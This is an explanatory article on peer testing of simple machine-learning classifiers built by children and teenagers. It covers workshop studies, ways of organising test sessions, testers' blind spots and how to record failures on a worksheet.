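# Peer testing of machine-learning models built by non-experts

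## What peer testing is and which models it is used on

In peer testing, people with no formal training in machine learning try out the models their peers have built and write down where the models fail. They do this live, usually in the same room. Most of the direct evidence about peer testing comes from small workshops where children and teenagers built classifiers, which are programs that assign each input, such as a picture or a sound, to one of a fixed set of classes.

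In *Not Just Training, Also Testing*, Morales-Navarro, Shah and Kafai (2023) followed 11 teenagers aged 13 to 15 through a two-week workshop at a science centre in the north-eastern United States. Two of them, Armando and Jamal (all names from these studies are pseudonyms), made a plush toy for small children that listened for key words and played the matching tune, so that the word "twinkle" set off *Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star*. The toy used a sound classifier with four classes: "row", "twinkle", "ball" and background noise. When their classmate Aashvi tried it, the classifier got "row" wrong most of the time. "It seems confused on what it hears," she said, and she advised the pair to add recordings of different voices. Three different testers found the same problem and gave the same advice. The teenagers recorded such results on worksheets, and the researchers counted 50 of them across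 the workshop.

Each of those results is a failure case: an input for which the classifier's answer differs from the answer the tester expected.

### How a non-expert builds a classifier

The workshops relied heavily on Teachable Machine, a Google website for training models without code. Google's *Teachable Machine 2.0 makes AI easier for everyone* describes the process. The builder first chooses the classes, such as two origami shapes, a ghost and a flower. She holds each shape in front of the webcam while the tool records pictures of it, and these labelled pictures are the training data. One click starts the training, which runs in the browser. The camera then stays on, and the page shows a confidence score for each class, which changes as she moves the paper. Giving the running model new inputs and watching its answers is live testing. If she dislikes the results, she changes the examples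 and trains again. She can also export the finished model to a website or a device. Armando and Jamal connected theirs to a small circuit board in the toy.

This routine takes surprisingly little data. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) watched 14 children aged 7 to 13 train image classifiers on origami. The children recorded an average of 61 pictures per class, with a range of 10 to 1,058. The highest count came from a boy who wanted to see how far it would go. A network trained from scratch needs far more pictures, but Teachable Machine needs only a few dozen because it reuses most of a network that has already learned to recognise other things, a technique known as transfer learning.

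In Google's *TensorFlow.js*, a tutorial for web developers, the reader rebuilds Teachable Machine piece by piece and can inspect each step. The program takes a frame from the webcam, 640 by 480 pixels, and squashes it into a square of 224 by 224. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. The program divides each value by 255, which turns the picture into a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1.

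That list goes into MobileNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled images, to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart. In training, its lower layers learned to detect lines, textures and shapes, which are useful for recognising nearly anything. Its last layers turn those features into one of the 1,000 names. The names aren't needed here, so the tutorial uses a copy without those last layers. This copy outputs a list of 1,024 numbers that describes the picture, called a feature vector or embedding. The whole method assumes that similar pictures give similar embeddings.

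The builder's examples train only a small add-on, called the head, while MobileNet itself stays frozen. The head passes the 1,024 numbers through a layer of 128 units and ends in one output per class, which makes about 131,000 adjustable weights. Training goes through the examples ten times in batches of five, so 60 ghosts and 60 flowers lead to 240 small corrections, which a modern laptop can make quickly. MobileNet learned the harder task, getting from pixels to shapes, before the builder began. The head only has to find a boundary between two groups of points that MobileNet has, with luck, already separated.

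The confidence scores come from the head's last step. If z_k is the raw output for class k, and there are K classes, the score for that class is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

All the scores are positive and they add up to 1. With two classes and raw outputs of 2 and 0, the scores are 88% and 12%; with outputs of 4 and 0 they are 98% and 2%. Nothing in this arithmetic compares the answer with the world, so a score of 98% need not mean that the answer is right 98 times in 100. One of the children in the origami study, Sandy, got a steady 100% for the wrong class. Nor can all the scores be low at once. Hold a coffee mug up to the ghost-and-flower classifier and one of the two classes will still get at least 50%, because the formula has no way to express "neither". A builder who wants that option has to make a class for it, which is what the background class in the plush toy was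 for. (It worked badly: another tester, Rafik, found that random noise came out as key words.)

The children in the origami study used an older version of Teachable Machine. According to Dwivedi and colleagues, a different pretrained network, SqueezeNet, produced the list of numbers for each picture, and the tool compared a new picture's list with those of the stored examples to find the closest class. This version used the same principle and therefore had the same weakness.

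The weakness is that the network describes the whole frame, and nothing marks which part of it is the origami. The head can separate the classes using any of the 1,024 numbers that happens to differ between them. If the builder wears a blue coat in every picture of one class, the head can learn to recognize the coat instead of the origami. This happened to a boy named Kevin, whose coat triggered the class he had meant for a blue origami. When Ben held up origami to a classifier that Penny had trained with her own face and shirt in view, its answers jumped from class to class. Adding more pictures of the same kind doesn't help, because they fit the wrong rule as well as the right one.

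The same is true of sound, because a microphone records the room along with the word. Armando and Jamal had collected their samples in the gardens, and Armando partly blamed their trouble on the louder room where the others tested the toy.

### Who chooses the inputs

A builder can do live testing alone. It becomes peer testing when other builders with similar experience supply the inputs. Researchers have organised peer testing in two ways.

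The plush toy went through builder-led testing, in which the builder is present and decides what to test. Armando and Jamal invited classmates over and chose what to try. *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) describes a later workshop in which 13 teenagers aged 14 and 15 carried out peer audits. The builders wrote a factsheet, a short statement of what the project was for, what its classes were and how it should behave, and then handed the project over to auditors. The auditors chose their own inputs and logged each one with the class they expected and the class they got. Every five minutes the project passed to new auditors. At the end, auditors read the full log and wrote a report on the whole project.

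Suppose the toy were also audited. In the builder-led session, Aashvi tries the words Armando and Jamal ask her to try, and they learn immediately that "row" fails. In an audit, she would have only their factsheet and couldn't ask them what they meant. She might try things they had never considered, such as whispering or singing "row", or saying "grow" to see whether the tune starts anyway. A builder-led session can end with a list of words that failed, but her audit report would also have to make a claim about the toy, perhaps that it works for its makers' voices in a quiet room and hardly otherwise.

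Whether a result counts as a failure depends on what people expect, and expectations differ. One pair in the audit workshop made a game in which players drew a given shape and an image classifier checked the result. Auditors reported that it did badly on "curvy squares that don't have super sharp angles". This is a failure if the builders wanted to accept any square a child might draw, but not if they wanted only neat ones. A good factsheet makes such expectations clear before anyone starts logging failures.

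The word "audit" comes from research on large commercial systems, where outsiders query an algorithm repeatedly to draw conclusions about its inner workings and its effects on people. According to Morales-Navarro and colleagues, auditing differs from ordinary testing because it is systematic, aims at conclusions about the system rather than single inputs, and is usually done by independent third parties. The classroom version keeps the first two features, but its auditors were less independent because they had known the builders for at least a year and were about to have their own projects audited by them.

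Peer testing can be compared with two methods that professionals use, red-teaming and held-out test sets. In red-teaming, assigned testers deliberately search a system for harmful or unwanted behaviour, whereas a peer tester mostly wants to know whether the system works. A held-out test set is a collection of labelled examples that the builder keeps out of training and uses to measure performance. It yields a figure, such as the share of correct answers, that a handful of live trials can't supply. The workshop with the plush toy used no such measure.

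### From fraction software to classifiers

Children tested software for adult designers long before they tested it for each other. In the 1960s, Cynthia Solomon and Seymour Papert held long series of test sessions with children to refine Logo, a programming language made for them. The adults designed the language and interpreted what the children did.

In the late 1980s the education researchers Idit Harel and Yasmin Kafai had children design software. Harel and Papert (1990), in *Software Design as a Learning Environment*, describe a class of 17 fourth-graders at a public school in Boston who spent about four hours a week for 15 weeks writing Logo programs to teach fractions. Third-graders visited once a month to try the programs, an activity the project called "evaluating". The fourth-graders gave demonstrations, and pairs of children then discussed the fractions, the code or the design.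 Harel and Papert valued these visits mainly because they made the designers feel that they were making a real product for real people, rather than because they helped to find bugs. Kafai and Harel also had older pupils act as outside "consultants", who examined younger children's software and helped to diagnose its problems, a role they likened to playing doctor.

Kafai distinguished the two arrangements in 1998. She found that designers gain from running the test themselves because they see what their users need, and that when outsiders evaluate, they gain too because they apply what they learned from making their own software. Builder-led testing and the peer audit descend fairly directly from these two forms. Kafai's distinction concerns who learns and doesn't settle which arrangement finds more faults.

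The practice reached machine learning around 2018. Dwivedi and colleagues held their first session in February 2018 with eight children and a second in October 2019 with six. The children worked in pairs, each trained a classifier, and then they swapped. Reports of the builder-led workshop and the audit workshop were published in 2023 and 2024, respectively. Morales-Navarro and colleagues knew of no earlier study of young people auditing models as outsiders.

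A consultant who reads the code of a Logo program that draws a third instead of a half can point to the faulty line, but a trained classifier has no such line. In *Teaching Machine Learning in K–12 Computing Education*, Tedre, Toivonen and colleagues (2021) repeat the observation that such models are opaque composites of millions of parameters, and that their effectiveness can be established statistically but not proved. A peer tester can therefore show that a model fails on an input, and can guess at the reason from the training data, but can't locate the fault in the model. Tedre and colleagues also found remarkably few studies of how people learn to train, test and improve such systems, which is one reason the evidence on peer testing is still so limited.

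### What non-experts build

The first Teachable Machine, from 2017, allowed three classes and took its pictures from a camera. Google Creative Lab's *Teachable Machine* (2019) introduced a version that handles images, sounds and body poses. The Next Web (2019) reported at the launch that this version also removed the three-class limit and let people upload their own data. Chen, Pitaru and colleagues (2020), in *Teachable Machine*, counted over 182,000 users in 201 countries and over 125,000 models. Similar tools from the same years include Machine Learning for Kids, which drew on IBM's Watson, and Cognimates, which added machine learning to block-based programming.

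Google's examples of how people have used these tools include sorting machines and an attempt to improve communication for people with impaired speech. Projects in the two workshops for teenagers included a bracelet game that scored dance moves, a classifier for recyclable materials, a fighting game controlled with punches and kicks, and a motion-sensing glove that recognised basketball moves (auditors found that it kept failing for players six feet or taller). All of these models have a handful of classes and run in front of the person testing them, and this is the kind of model for which peer testing has a track record.

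*Teaching Machine Learning Fundamentals with LEGO Robotics* (Sydora, Er and Muehlebach, 2026) presents Machine Learning with Bricks, a free web platform on which students aged 12 to 17 collect data and train LEGO robots without programming. *Breakable Machine*, a classroom game from 2025, teaches through spoofing, or deliberately fooling a model. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) covers no-code visual workflows and structured guidance for beginners.

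The LEGO platform covers three methods, which don't all suit peer testing equally well. K-nearest neighbours is commonly used as a classifier, so a tester can compare the expected class with the actual one, as before. Linear regression predicts a number, so the tester must first decide how large an error counts as a failure. Q-learning trains a robot by reward over many moves. If the robot ends up in the wrong place, the tester may have to write down a whole sequence of actions, rather than a single wrong word as with the plush toy.

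## Why builders miss failures in their own models

For three reasons, a builder who tests her own classifier usually sees it work, even if it works for hardly anyone else. She tests it with the same face or voice, room, and camera or microphone that she used for the training data. She tends to try inputs that she expects to work. She also knows how people should use the model, so she adjusts her behavior to suit it, often without noticing. Having someone else test the model helps a lot with some of these problems but very little with others.

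### The same voice in the same room

In a hypothetical example, a sound classifier might get 2% of its builder's utterances wrong and 40% of a stranger's. A gap like that can easily arise when every training example is in the builder's voice, because training then doesn't penalize the classifier for relying on the builder's pitch or accent.

If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is

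1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the model fails on 2% of the builder's words and 40% of a stranger's, the builder has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one failure in 20 tests (1 − 0.98^20). The stranger has about a 92% chance in five tests (1 − 0.6^5). The builder would need about 126 tests to reach the same figure, and she would be finding the rare failures on her own voice, which may have little to do with the ones strangers run into.

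A builder can miss failures in her model without being careless. If she tests a classifier on herself twenty times without an error, she has decent evidence that it works for her, but very little evidence that it works for anyone else.

The 92% assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from one stranger. Suppose the 40% is an average over two groups, with the classifier failing on 80% of utterances from half of all strangers and on none from the other half. One stranger making five tests then finds a failure only about half the time, because the classifier never fails for half of all strangers. Five strangers saying one word each still have a 92% chance of finding one. So if voices vary a lot, it's better to spread a few tests over several people than to get them all from one.

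### What a swap exposed

The origami study by Dwivedi and colleagues shows the same thing happening with pictures. The children first talked about things they had taught other people and watched videos about Teachable Machine. They then trained their classifiers, swapped them in pairs, and presented them to the whole group. Twelve adults worked alongside the children and sometimes tested the classifiers.

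The classifiers often went wrong when partners held up the same origami that the builders had used. Many children had trained with their own faces in view, so when they tested their own classifiers, the classifier could use the face as well as the origami. Ben had trained his classifier while moving about in the frame. When Alan tried it, he moved a paper flower towards and away from the camera, but the classifier gave the right class only when he held the flower on his forehead. John's classifier worked for John, but its predictions fluctuated when an adult partner took his place.

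Clothes and colours caused similar trouble. Alan had recorded some of his pictures with Denny in the background in a tie-dye shirt, and an adult pointed out that the classifier had learned to recognise Denny. Ben tested Penny's classifier with a yellow ghost and decided that it was mixing up two classes because both were yellow.

Three children, Amber, Caleb and Ben, moved the origami in a wave while recording, and Caleb was convinced that this worked better. The classifier judges one frame at a time and can't detect movement, though the waves may have helped by adding pictures from more angles. All three children found no problems when they tested their own classifiers but ran into problems when they demonstrated them to the group. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, because the builders and the models were the same. A presentation may differ from a desk in lighting, background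 and distance from the camera, and any of these could have caused the problems.

The study is good evidence that builders overlook failures of this kind, but it doesn't show how many they overlook or how much the swap added. Dwivedi and colleagues didn't count the failures that partners found and builders had missed, and they had no comparison group that spent the same time testing alone. Adults prompted several of the discoveries, and the children were probably better at testing than most because they belonged to a design team that regularly evaluated new technology.

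### Trying what ought to work

A change of face or voice helps only with the inputs that somebody tries. People tend to choose inputs that confirm what they already believe, a habit psychologists have studied since Peter Wason's rule-discovery experiment of 1960. Participants in his task learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they propose other triples to work out the rule. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" will typically try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and try 20, 22, 24. The actual rule is that the numbers go up. She could discover her mistake by trying 1, 2, 3, but she has no reason to try it unless she is looking for a triple that her theory rules out.

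*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) examines the same habit in a practical setting. In two experiments, people with differing levels of expertise tested software against a written specification. They mostly tested the functions the specification explicitly described and neglected everything else. More expertise and a fuller specification reduced this tendency, but only partly.

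Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors. In every condition, testers favored tests designed to show that the program works. In a second study, testers talked aloud as they worked, and they based their ideas about what to check on the specification. Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (1993), in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, found about four tests designed to show that the program works for every test that challenges it. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification made one up and were still biased.

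An experiment at the Indian software company Infosys gives an idea of how much this matters. In *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*, Causevic, Shukla and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned staff volunteers to write tests before the code, to do the same with negative testing added, or to write tests after the code. A negative test checks behavior that the requirements don't explicitly mention. Negative tests made up 29% of the tests but revealed 71% of the defects that the tests found. Assuming the two kinds of test found different defects, a negative test found about six times as many as a positive one, on average. That ratio would probably shrink if people wrote mostly negative tests, because the easily found defects would soon run out.

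For the plush toy, a positive test is to say "twinkle" clearly and wait for the tune. A negative test might be a cough, the word "wrinkle", or two people talking at once. The software experiments involved adults and conventional programs, so the four-to-one ratio may not hold for children with a webcam. In the origami study, the children started with inputs that resembled their training pictures, but then tried to confuse the classifiers with new faces, hands and other origami. In a 2021 study summarised by Morales-Navarro and colleagues, Stefania Druga and Amy Ko also saw children aged 7 to 12 think up both common and unusual cases. Perhaps it helps that fooling a classifier is more fun than checking a specification. *Breakable Machine*, a 2025 classroom game about spoofing a model, relies on that fun.

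The experiments give little support to the idea that builders go easy on a model because it is theirs and that a peer would be harder on it. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman could decide whether a program contained errors, so their testers were working on somebody else's program, and the testers were still biased. A peer who reads a factsheet and tries only what it mentions has the same habit as the builder.

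With classifiers, though, even an unimaginative test by a new person can be very useful. Conventional software generally responds the same way to a typed command whoever enters it, so a second tester who repeats the first one's inputs learns nothing. A speech classifier receives a different input when a different person says the same word, so Aashvi could find the toy's trouble with "row" just by saying it.

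### Adjusting to the model

Amber had trained her origami classifier with her head in the picture. When she demonstrated it to the group, the camera caught only a small part of her head, and the classifier gave the right class with a low score. "It reaches 60 the more I put my head up," she said. She had learned how to position herself to make the model work. A visitor would not have known that her head position mattered, and would have reported that the classifier had low confidence on the origami.

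Abigail Zimmermann-Niefield and colleagues described a plainer case in *Youth Learning Machine Learning through Building Models of Athletic Moves* (2019). According to Morales-Navarro and colleagues' account of it, a student found that a model for classifying movements didn't perform as expected, and decided to change the test movements instead of trying to fix the model.

When a movement model fails, its builder can easily change how she moves instead of fixing the model. The Laboratory for Playful Computation's *ALPACA ML* describes a toolkit for building movement models, in which a smartphone collects sensor readings over Bluetooth and the finished model gives feedback on a movement such as a golf chip. With an image model, a builder can glance at a row of thumbnails and notice that her coat is in all of them. But sensor readings are several streams of numbers changing over time, which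 Dwivedi and colleagues point out are hard to visualise and compare, so she may not be able to see what was wrong with her examples. Recording new ones takes work, while swinging her arm a little differently takes a second and is a sensible solution if she wants the model working that afternoon.

This adjustment hides the failure, because the next test passes and the builder may not remember that she had to change anything. One student's decision can't show how common this is, but a second study by the same group, *Youth Making Machine Learning Models for Gesture-Controlled Interactive Media* (2020), found a related pattern. Its young participants often tested a model repeatedly without changing it, and said that testing alone could improve it.

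A builder who repeats a gesture until the model recognizes it, and then stops, always ends on a success, so she could easily get the impression that the model works. Even a model that fails 40% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%, of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The builder may also be getting better at making the gesture in a way the model recognizes, even though the model hasn't changed.

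A peer hasn't had the builder's practice at using the model. In builder-led testing she can pick it up quickly, because the builder stands next to her and will naturally say "closer" or "not so fast" when something goes wrong. The model then stops failing for her too, and the failure goes unrecorded unless someone writes down her first attempt. A peer auditor gets no such coaching, so she is more likely to use the model as a newcomer would.

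### Deciding that the model is good enough

Builders can also miss failures because they seldom test. In the 2020 study, young people rarely tested their models on their own initiative, and alternated between testing and training only when the researchers prompted them. Morales-Navarro and colleagues therefore scheduled testing sessions in their own workshop.

Builders who do test have to decide when to stop, and the children in the origami study used the confidence score to decide. According to Dwivedi and colleagues, they took a steady 100% for the right class as success, a steady 100% for the wrong class as a mistake, and rapid jumps between classes as a sign that the classifier was confused. John, Sandy and Amber kept training until the score reached 100%.

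This is a poor stopping rule for a builder testing her own model. A coat like Kevin's can keep the score high for as long as she wears it, so if she follows the rule, she will stop while the fault is still there. The rule also encourages builders to make the task easier. Some children reached 100% by choosing objects that looked very different from one another, or by zooming in until no background was left. One child, trying to repair his origami classifier, turned it into a colour detector.

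Dwivedi and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing children the scores, and they have a good argument. Sandy had used 100% as her target, but she also used the score to investigate. She and an adult swapped her glasses and the adult's scarf in front of the camera and watched what happened to the answers. Sandy concluded that the classifier was "clearly focusing on the glasses and the scarf". A child who could see only the winning class would have had less evidence. The score is much more useful for comparing inputs than as a final mark, especially when the builder has supplied all the inputs.

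Adults make a similar mistake with accuracy, the share of examples that a model gets right. *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) used interviews and surveys to study how people without formal training build machine-learning models for their own purposes. According to a summary by Dwivedi and colleagues, these non-experts were more satisfied with their models than experts were, and trusted them more. They tended to treat accuracy as the only measure of performance and aimed for a figure that "looked good". When they could choose how much data to train on, they tended to take as much as possible and paid less attention to its quality or to the balance between classes.

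Accuracy is a better measure than a confidence score because it compares the model's answers with the correct ones, but the result depends on who supplies the test examples. If the builder records a hundred utterances, trains on eighty and tests on the other twenty, all hundred are of her voice in her room. The hypothetical sound classifier described earlier would score about 98% on such a test but would be wrong two times in five when a stranger used it.

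### Blind spots that peers share

Peers can find these failures only where they differ from the builder, and peers are often similar. The teenagers who tested the plush toy were close in age, and those in the study had attended the same programme for at least a year. Nine of the eleven had already taken computer science courses or workshops, so they probably had similar ideas about how to speak to a machine. They did differ in voice and build, and several of the problems they raised concerned those differences. But Armando and Jamal had made the toy for small children, and no tester had a small child's voice.

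Suppose that, in the earlier example, the classmate has the same accent as the builder and tests in the room where she recorded, so the classifier fails on 10% of the classmate's utterances instead of 40%. (The 10% figure is also invented.) Five tests by the classmate then have a 41% chance of revealing a failure, down from 92% but still far higher than the chance of just under 10% for the builder's own five tests.

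Some failures depend on a condition that nobody in the group can supply. If a toy fails only for four-year-olds, a class of thirty teenagers can test it all week and find nothing. Their agreement that it works may look convincing, but it would mislead anyone who used their reports to estimate how many failures were left. A single visit from a four-year-old would be more useful than that week of testing.

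## Setting up, running and recording a session

The organiser of a peer-testing session first has to decide who will pick the inputs. This decision determines the format, which affects every later step: choosing and briefing the testers, planning the inputs, testing, and recording and discussing the results.

### Choosing a format

Builder-led testing needs the least preparation. In the plush-toy workshop, Morales-Navarro and colleagues scheduled four testing sessions, two each week. On the testing days of the second week, the teenagers worked on their projects first and tested afterwards. Everyone tested at the same time, so a builder looking for a tester didn't have to interrupt anyone's work. The builders filled in the worksheet themselves. This format suits a model that is still changing, because the builder sees each failure happen, can ask the tester about it and can retrain the model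 the same afternoon. Its weakness is that builders decide what to try on their own models and what to write down.

A peer audit takes longer to prepare, because the builders have to write a factsheet first, but it gives a more independent result. In Morales-Navarro and colleagues' audit workshop, the teenagers practised on simple image classifiers in the first week and audited each other's final projects in the second. Both times, they took five-minute turns until they had tried every project but their own. In their reports, they described when a project worked as expected and when it didn't, and suggested what the builders could do next.

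With seven projects, a full rotation takes six five-minute turns, or half an hour. Short turns expose each model to many different voices, heights and habits, but they leave little time to follow up a hunch. An auditor who discovers in her fourth minute that "grow" sets off the plush toy has only about a minute left to find out which other rhymes do too. If there are only three or four projects, ten-minute turns make more sense.

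*Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues) turns the search for failures into a contest for pupils aged 10 to 15. The teacher opens the game on the classroom projector, and the pupils join on their own devices by scanning a code. The teacher then picks a target class, such as "doctor" or "bear", and the pupils change their clothes, props, lighting or background to make an image classifier assign them that class with the highest confidence score they can manage. A leaderboard on the projector shows the best scores and the pictures that earned them, so other players can copy a trick and improve on it. The teacher can also unlock the training data and a heat map of the parts of the camera picture that contributed most to the classification. In one example, an empty drinking glass scored highly as "astronaut", apparently because every astronaut in the training pictures had a round glass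 visor.

Hilke and colleagues report no results and leave the evaluation of learning to future work, so nobody knows yet what pupils learn from the game or how many weaknesses a class will find. The game comes with its own classifiers, so strictly speaking it isn't peer testing, but a class can use the same rules to test each other's models. For example, players could compete to get the highest score for "flower" from a classmate's origami classifier without showing it a flower.

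Under these rules, players look for things that the classifier wrongly accepts as flowers, because they earn no points for showing that it rejects real ones. The leaderboard keeps only the best scores, so the builder learns how badly her model can fail but not how often. Players also copy each other. Once a drinking glass is on the leaderboard, the next ten entries will probably be drinking glasses, which helps players work out why a glass fools the classifier but doesn't help them find a different way to fool it. A teacher who wants variety could cover the leaderboard for the first ten minutes.

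None of these papers compares its format with another, so the choice has to depend on the purpose of the session. While models are changing every day, builder-led testing is a quick way to find the next thing to fix. An audit is worth the extra time once a builder is ready to say what her model does. The game is probably best as a warm-up, since it gets people to try strange inputs and requires no writing.

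### Choosing and briefing the testers

A class has a fixed number of testers, but the organiser can decide how to divide them among the models. Swapping models in pairs, as in the origami study, is simple and leaves nobody waiting. However, only one new child tests each model, and if that child loses interest, the model goes untested. Groups of three or four avoid both problems, but children spend some time waiting.

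Friends may also hesitate to report each other's failures. Maarek and McGregor (2017), in *Development of a Web Platform for Code Peer-Testing*, describe a website on which computer science students test each other's programs, and they considered hiding the students' names. They cite an experiment by Lan Li, who found that trainee teachers did better in peer assessment when it was anonymous. Li also found that training, in the form of a video about the stresses of peer assessment followed by discussion, could make up for the harm when people knew each other's names. Someone who talks to a friend's plush toy in front of the friend can't be anonymous, so in live testing the briefing has to provide this kind of training.

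A briefing can be short. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes three workshops on auditing search results, with four, nine and eight participants. Each began with a 20-minute introduction. The facilitators used slides to explain what an audit is, and the group then did one together, checking TikTok against an article of the EU's Digital Services Act that requires platforms to explain in plain language how they choose what to recommend. For a classifier, the equivalent is to test one model in front of everybody and fill in the first row of the worksheet together.

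The briefing should also include a request for ordinary inputs, because testers may not think of them as part of the job. When Morales-Navarro and colleagues interviewed the 13 teenagers after the audit workshop, nine talked about trying to break the systems. One of them, Richard, compared auditing to a game in which the auditor looks for "all the problems". The researchers point out that expert auditors are instead trying to understand a system. If a log records only attempts to break the model, the builder can't tell from it whether the model works in normal use.

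### Planning the inputs

Testers without a plan try whatever comes to mind, which makes it hard to draw conclusions afterwards. *Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) describes a more structured procedure, developed after two looser attempts. All three rounds used TikTok filters that redraw a user's picture with a generative model.

In the autumn round, teenagers aged 15 to 17 looked for moments when a filter didn't work as expected. They improvised some of their hypotheses and conclusions, and often collected data unmethodically. In the spring, the researchers explained the steps of an expert audit, but the teenagers in these earlier rounds tested only about five inputs. If a fault affects one picture in five, five independent tests will miss it about a third of the time (0.8^5), and 30 will miss it about once in 800 (0.8^30).

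In the summer, 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15 designed filters and audited each other's. This time the researchers gave them more time and specific help with each step.

| Step | Time | Help from the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop a hypothesis | 1.5 hours | Examples, a hypothesis worked out together, free play with the filter |
| 2. Generate inputs | 2 hours | A two-axis organiser to fill with at least 30 pictures |
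| 3. Run the tests | 2 hours | A table for inputs, outputs and notes |
| 4. Analyse the data | 1 hour | Suggestions, such as calculating percentages or describing the outputs in detail |
| 5. Report the results | 1 hour | Possible audiences, and reports from earlier workshops |

Two of the teenagers, Ishmael and Ziyi, audited a filter that was supposed to give people red hair, red clothes and a cloudy sky. After some free play, they suspected that it also made everyone look female. Choosing the inputs was one of the hardest parts for the teenagers, and a sheet called the organiser helped them do it. The sheet has one variable along each side, and testers place every picture on it before they run any tests. The pair began with pictures of male and female celebrities. Ishmael noticed that some people belonged in the middle, and an educator asked whether they wanted to include non-conforming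 people. Ziyi then suggested hair length as the other axis. They ended up with 33 pictures and also varied skin tone, although the sheet had no axis for it.

An organiser for the plush toy could list the speaker's voice along one side (low, high, a small child's) and the room along the other (quiet, people talking, music). With 30 inputs, testers can fill each of the nine squares three times and have three left for unusual inputs such as a cough. Empty squares show them what they haven't tried. The grid also helps them tell whether the voice or the room is causing failures. The voice is the more likely cause if the toy fails for high voices in every room, and the room is more likely if the toy fails for every voice when music is playing.

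A hypothesis helps testers organise their search, but it can also narrow it. Testers who suspect that a toy fails in noisy rooms may test it only there, and then they have no results from quiet rooms to compare with the failures. They should also include inputs for which the hypothesis predicts success.

Morales-Navarro and colleagues preferred to have all the inputs ready before testing began, since people who make up inputs as they go tend to react to whatever the system has just done. But a surprising failure is worth investigating while everyone still remembers what happened, so testers can finish the planned list first, then follow up on surprises and mark those rows as extras. Only the planned rows can support a claim about how often the model fails, because the extras focus on places where it had already failed and would make it look worse than it is.

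Ishmael and Ziyi's audit shows that teenagers can carry out all five steps, but not that they usually do it this well. The researchers chose the pair because their data and analysis were the most robust of the three recorded groups. Even this pair wrote that their inputs were 60% male, 30% female and 30% non-binary, which adds up to 120%, perhaps because they counted some pictures twice. Recording counts that had to add up to 33 would have exposed the problem right away.

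In the second week of the same workshop, the group tested the model behind the filters. Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning AI Auditing*, explain that the first week's groups had run about 30 tests each, which limited the conclusions they could draw. So the 14 teenagers pooled their work. They chose 25 occupations, put each into four prompts, such as "a tired [occupation]", and ran the resulting 100 prompts on 12 pictures, for 1,200 tests. Everyone used the same settings and entered the results in a shared spreadsheet. The schedule allowed two and a half hours for testing, so if all 14 worked in parallel, each ran a test about every 105 seconds. They had planned more tests, but dropped four occupations and several pictures for lack of time.

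The five steps take seven and a half hours in the first week's version. In a 90-minute lesson, the same proportions would give them 18, 24, 24, 12 and 12 minutes. Twenty-four minutes for 30 tests leaves 48 seconds each, enough to speak to a toy and write down a word but not to repeat anything. A class with so little time should pool its inputs, with each pair contributing five or six. It could also learn the method first on ready-made data. CRAFT's high-school lesson *How can I audit the algorithms behind everyday social media filters?* applies the five steps to a prepared database of inputs and outputs from TikTok's AI Manga filter.

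### Running the tests

The builder should stop changing the model before the first test. On Maarek and McGregor's website, students can upload new versions of their programs while they work alone, but not after the teacher opens the peer-testing stage. Classifiers need the same rule because retraining takes one click, and builders will be tempted to do it after the first bad result. If someone retrains partway through, the log will mix results from two models, and nobody will be able to tell from a row which one failed. The builder can save a numbered copy before testing and leave improvements until after the session.

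Two people can test faster than one if they split the work. Ishmael and Ziyi annotated their first two results together, and then Ziyi ran the tests while Ishmael took notes. This order is sensible because they had agreed on what to write down before they split up. In live testing, splitting the work also leaves the tester's hands free for the origami or the microphone.

The note-taker writes down the expected answer before the tester tries the input. Otherwise, once a lamp has come on or a tune has started, people can easily decide that this was a reasonable response to a mumbled word. The note-taker should also log the first attempt, even if the tester held the paper at an odd angle.

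### The worksheet

A live classifier leaves no trace of its answers unless someone writes them down. A good worksheet for this has seven columns, plus a line at the top for the version of the model, the device, the date and the starting time. Suppose a builder has made a classifier that switches a desk lamp on and off by voice, with the classes "on", "off" and "background". Three rows of its worksheet might look like this:

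| Input | Conditions | Expected class | Actual class | Confidence score | Repeats | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Off", normal voice | Tester B, 1 m from laptop, quiet room | off | off | 91–98% | 5 of 5 as expected | |
| "Off", normal voice | Tester B, 1 m from laptop, desk fan running | off | on (4 times), off (once) | 55–71% | 1 of 5 as expected | No fan noise in the training data? |
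| A cough | Tester B, 1 m from laptop, quiet room | background | off | 83–90% | 0 of 5 as expected | Sounds like the "f" in "off"? |

Recording the input and the conditions lets other people repeat the test, including the builder, who will want to do so after retraining the model. It also lets her compare rows. Only the fan differs between the first two rows, so it is the likely cause of the failure in the second. If Tester B had also moved to the back of the room, either change could have caused the failure. A code such as "Tester B" works as well as a name and keeps children's names off a sheet that may be shared.

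Recording the expected class lets the builder dispute it, for example by pointing out that her factsheet doesn't say the model can handle coughs. Recording the actual class shows which mistake the model made. After 40 rows, she can count how often the model mistook "off" for "on" and how often it did the reverse. If one mistake is much more common, she knows which class to look at first. Since the answer on the screen can change several times a second, testers need a common rule for reading it, such as taking the class that stays on top longest during the first three seconds.

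Confidence scores help her choose a remedy. She might set the lamp to ignore any answer that scores below 75%. It would then stop responding wrongly when the fan is running, but Tester B still couldn't switch the lamp off, and it would still respond to the cough. Each score in the table is for the class that scored highest.

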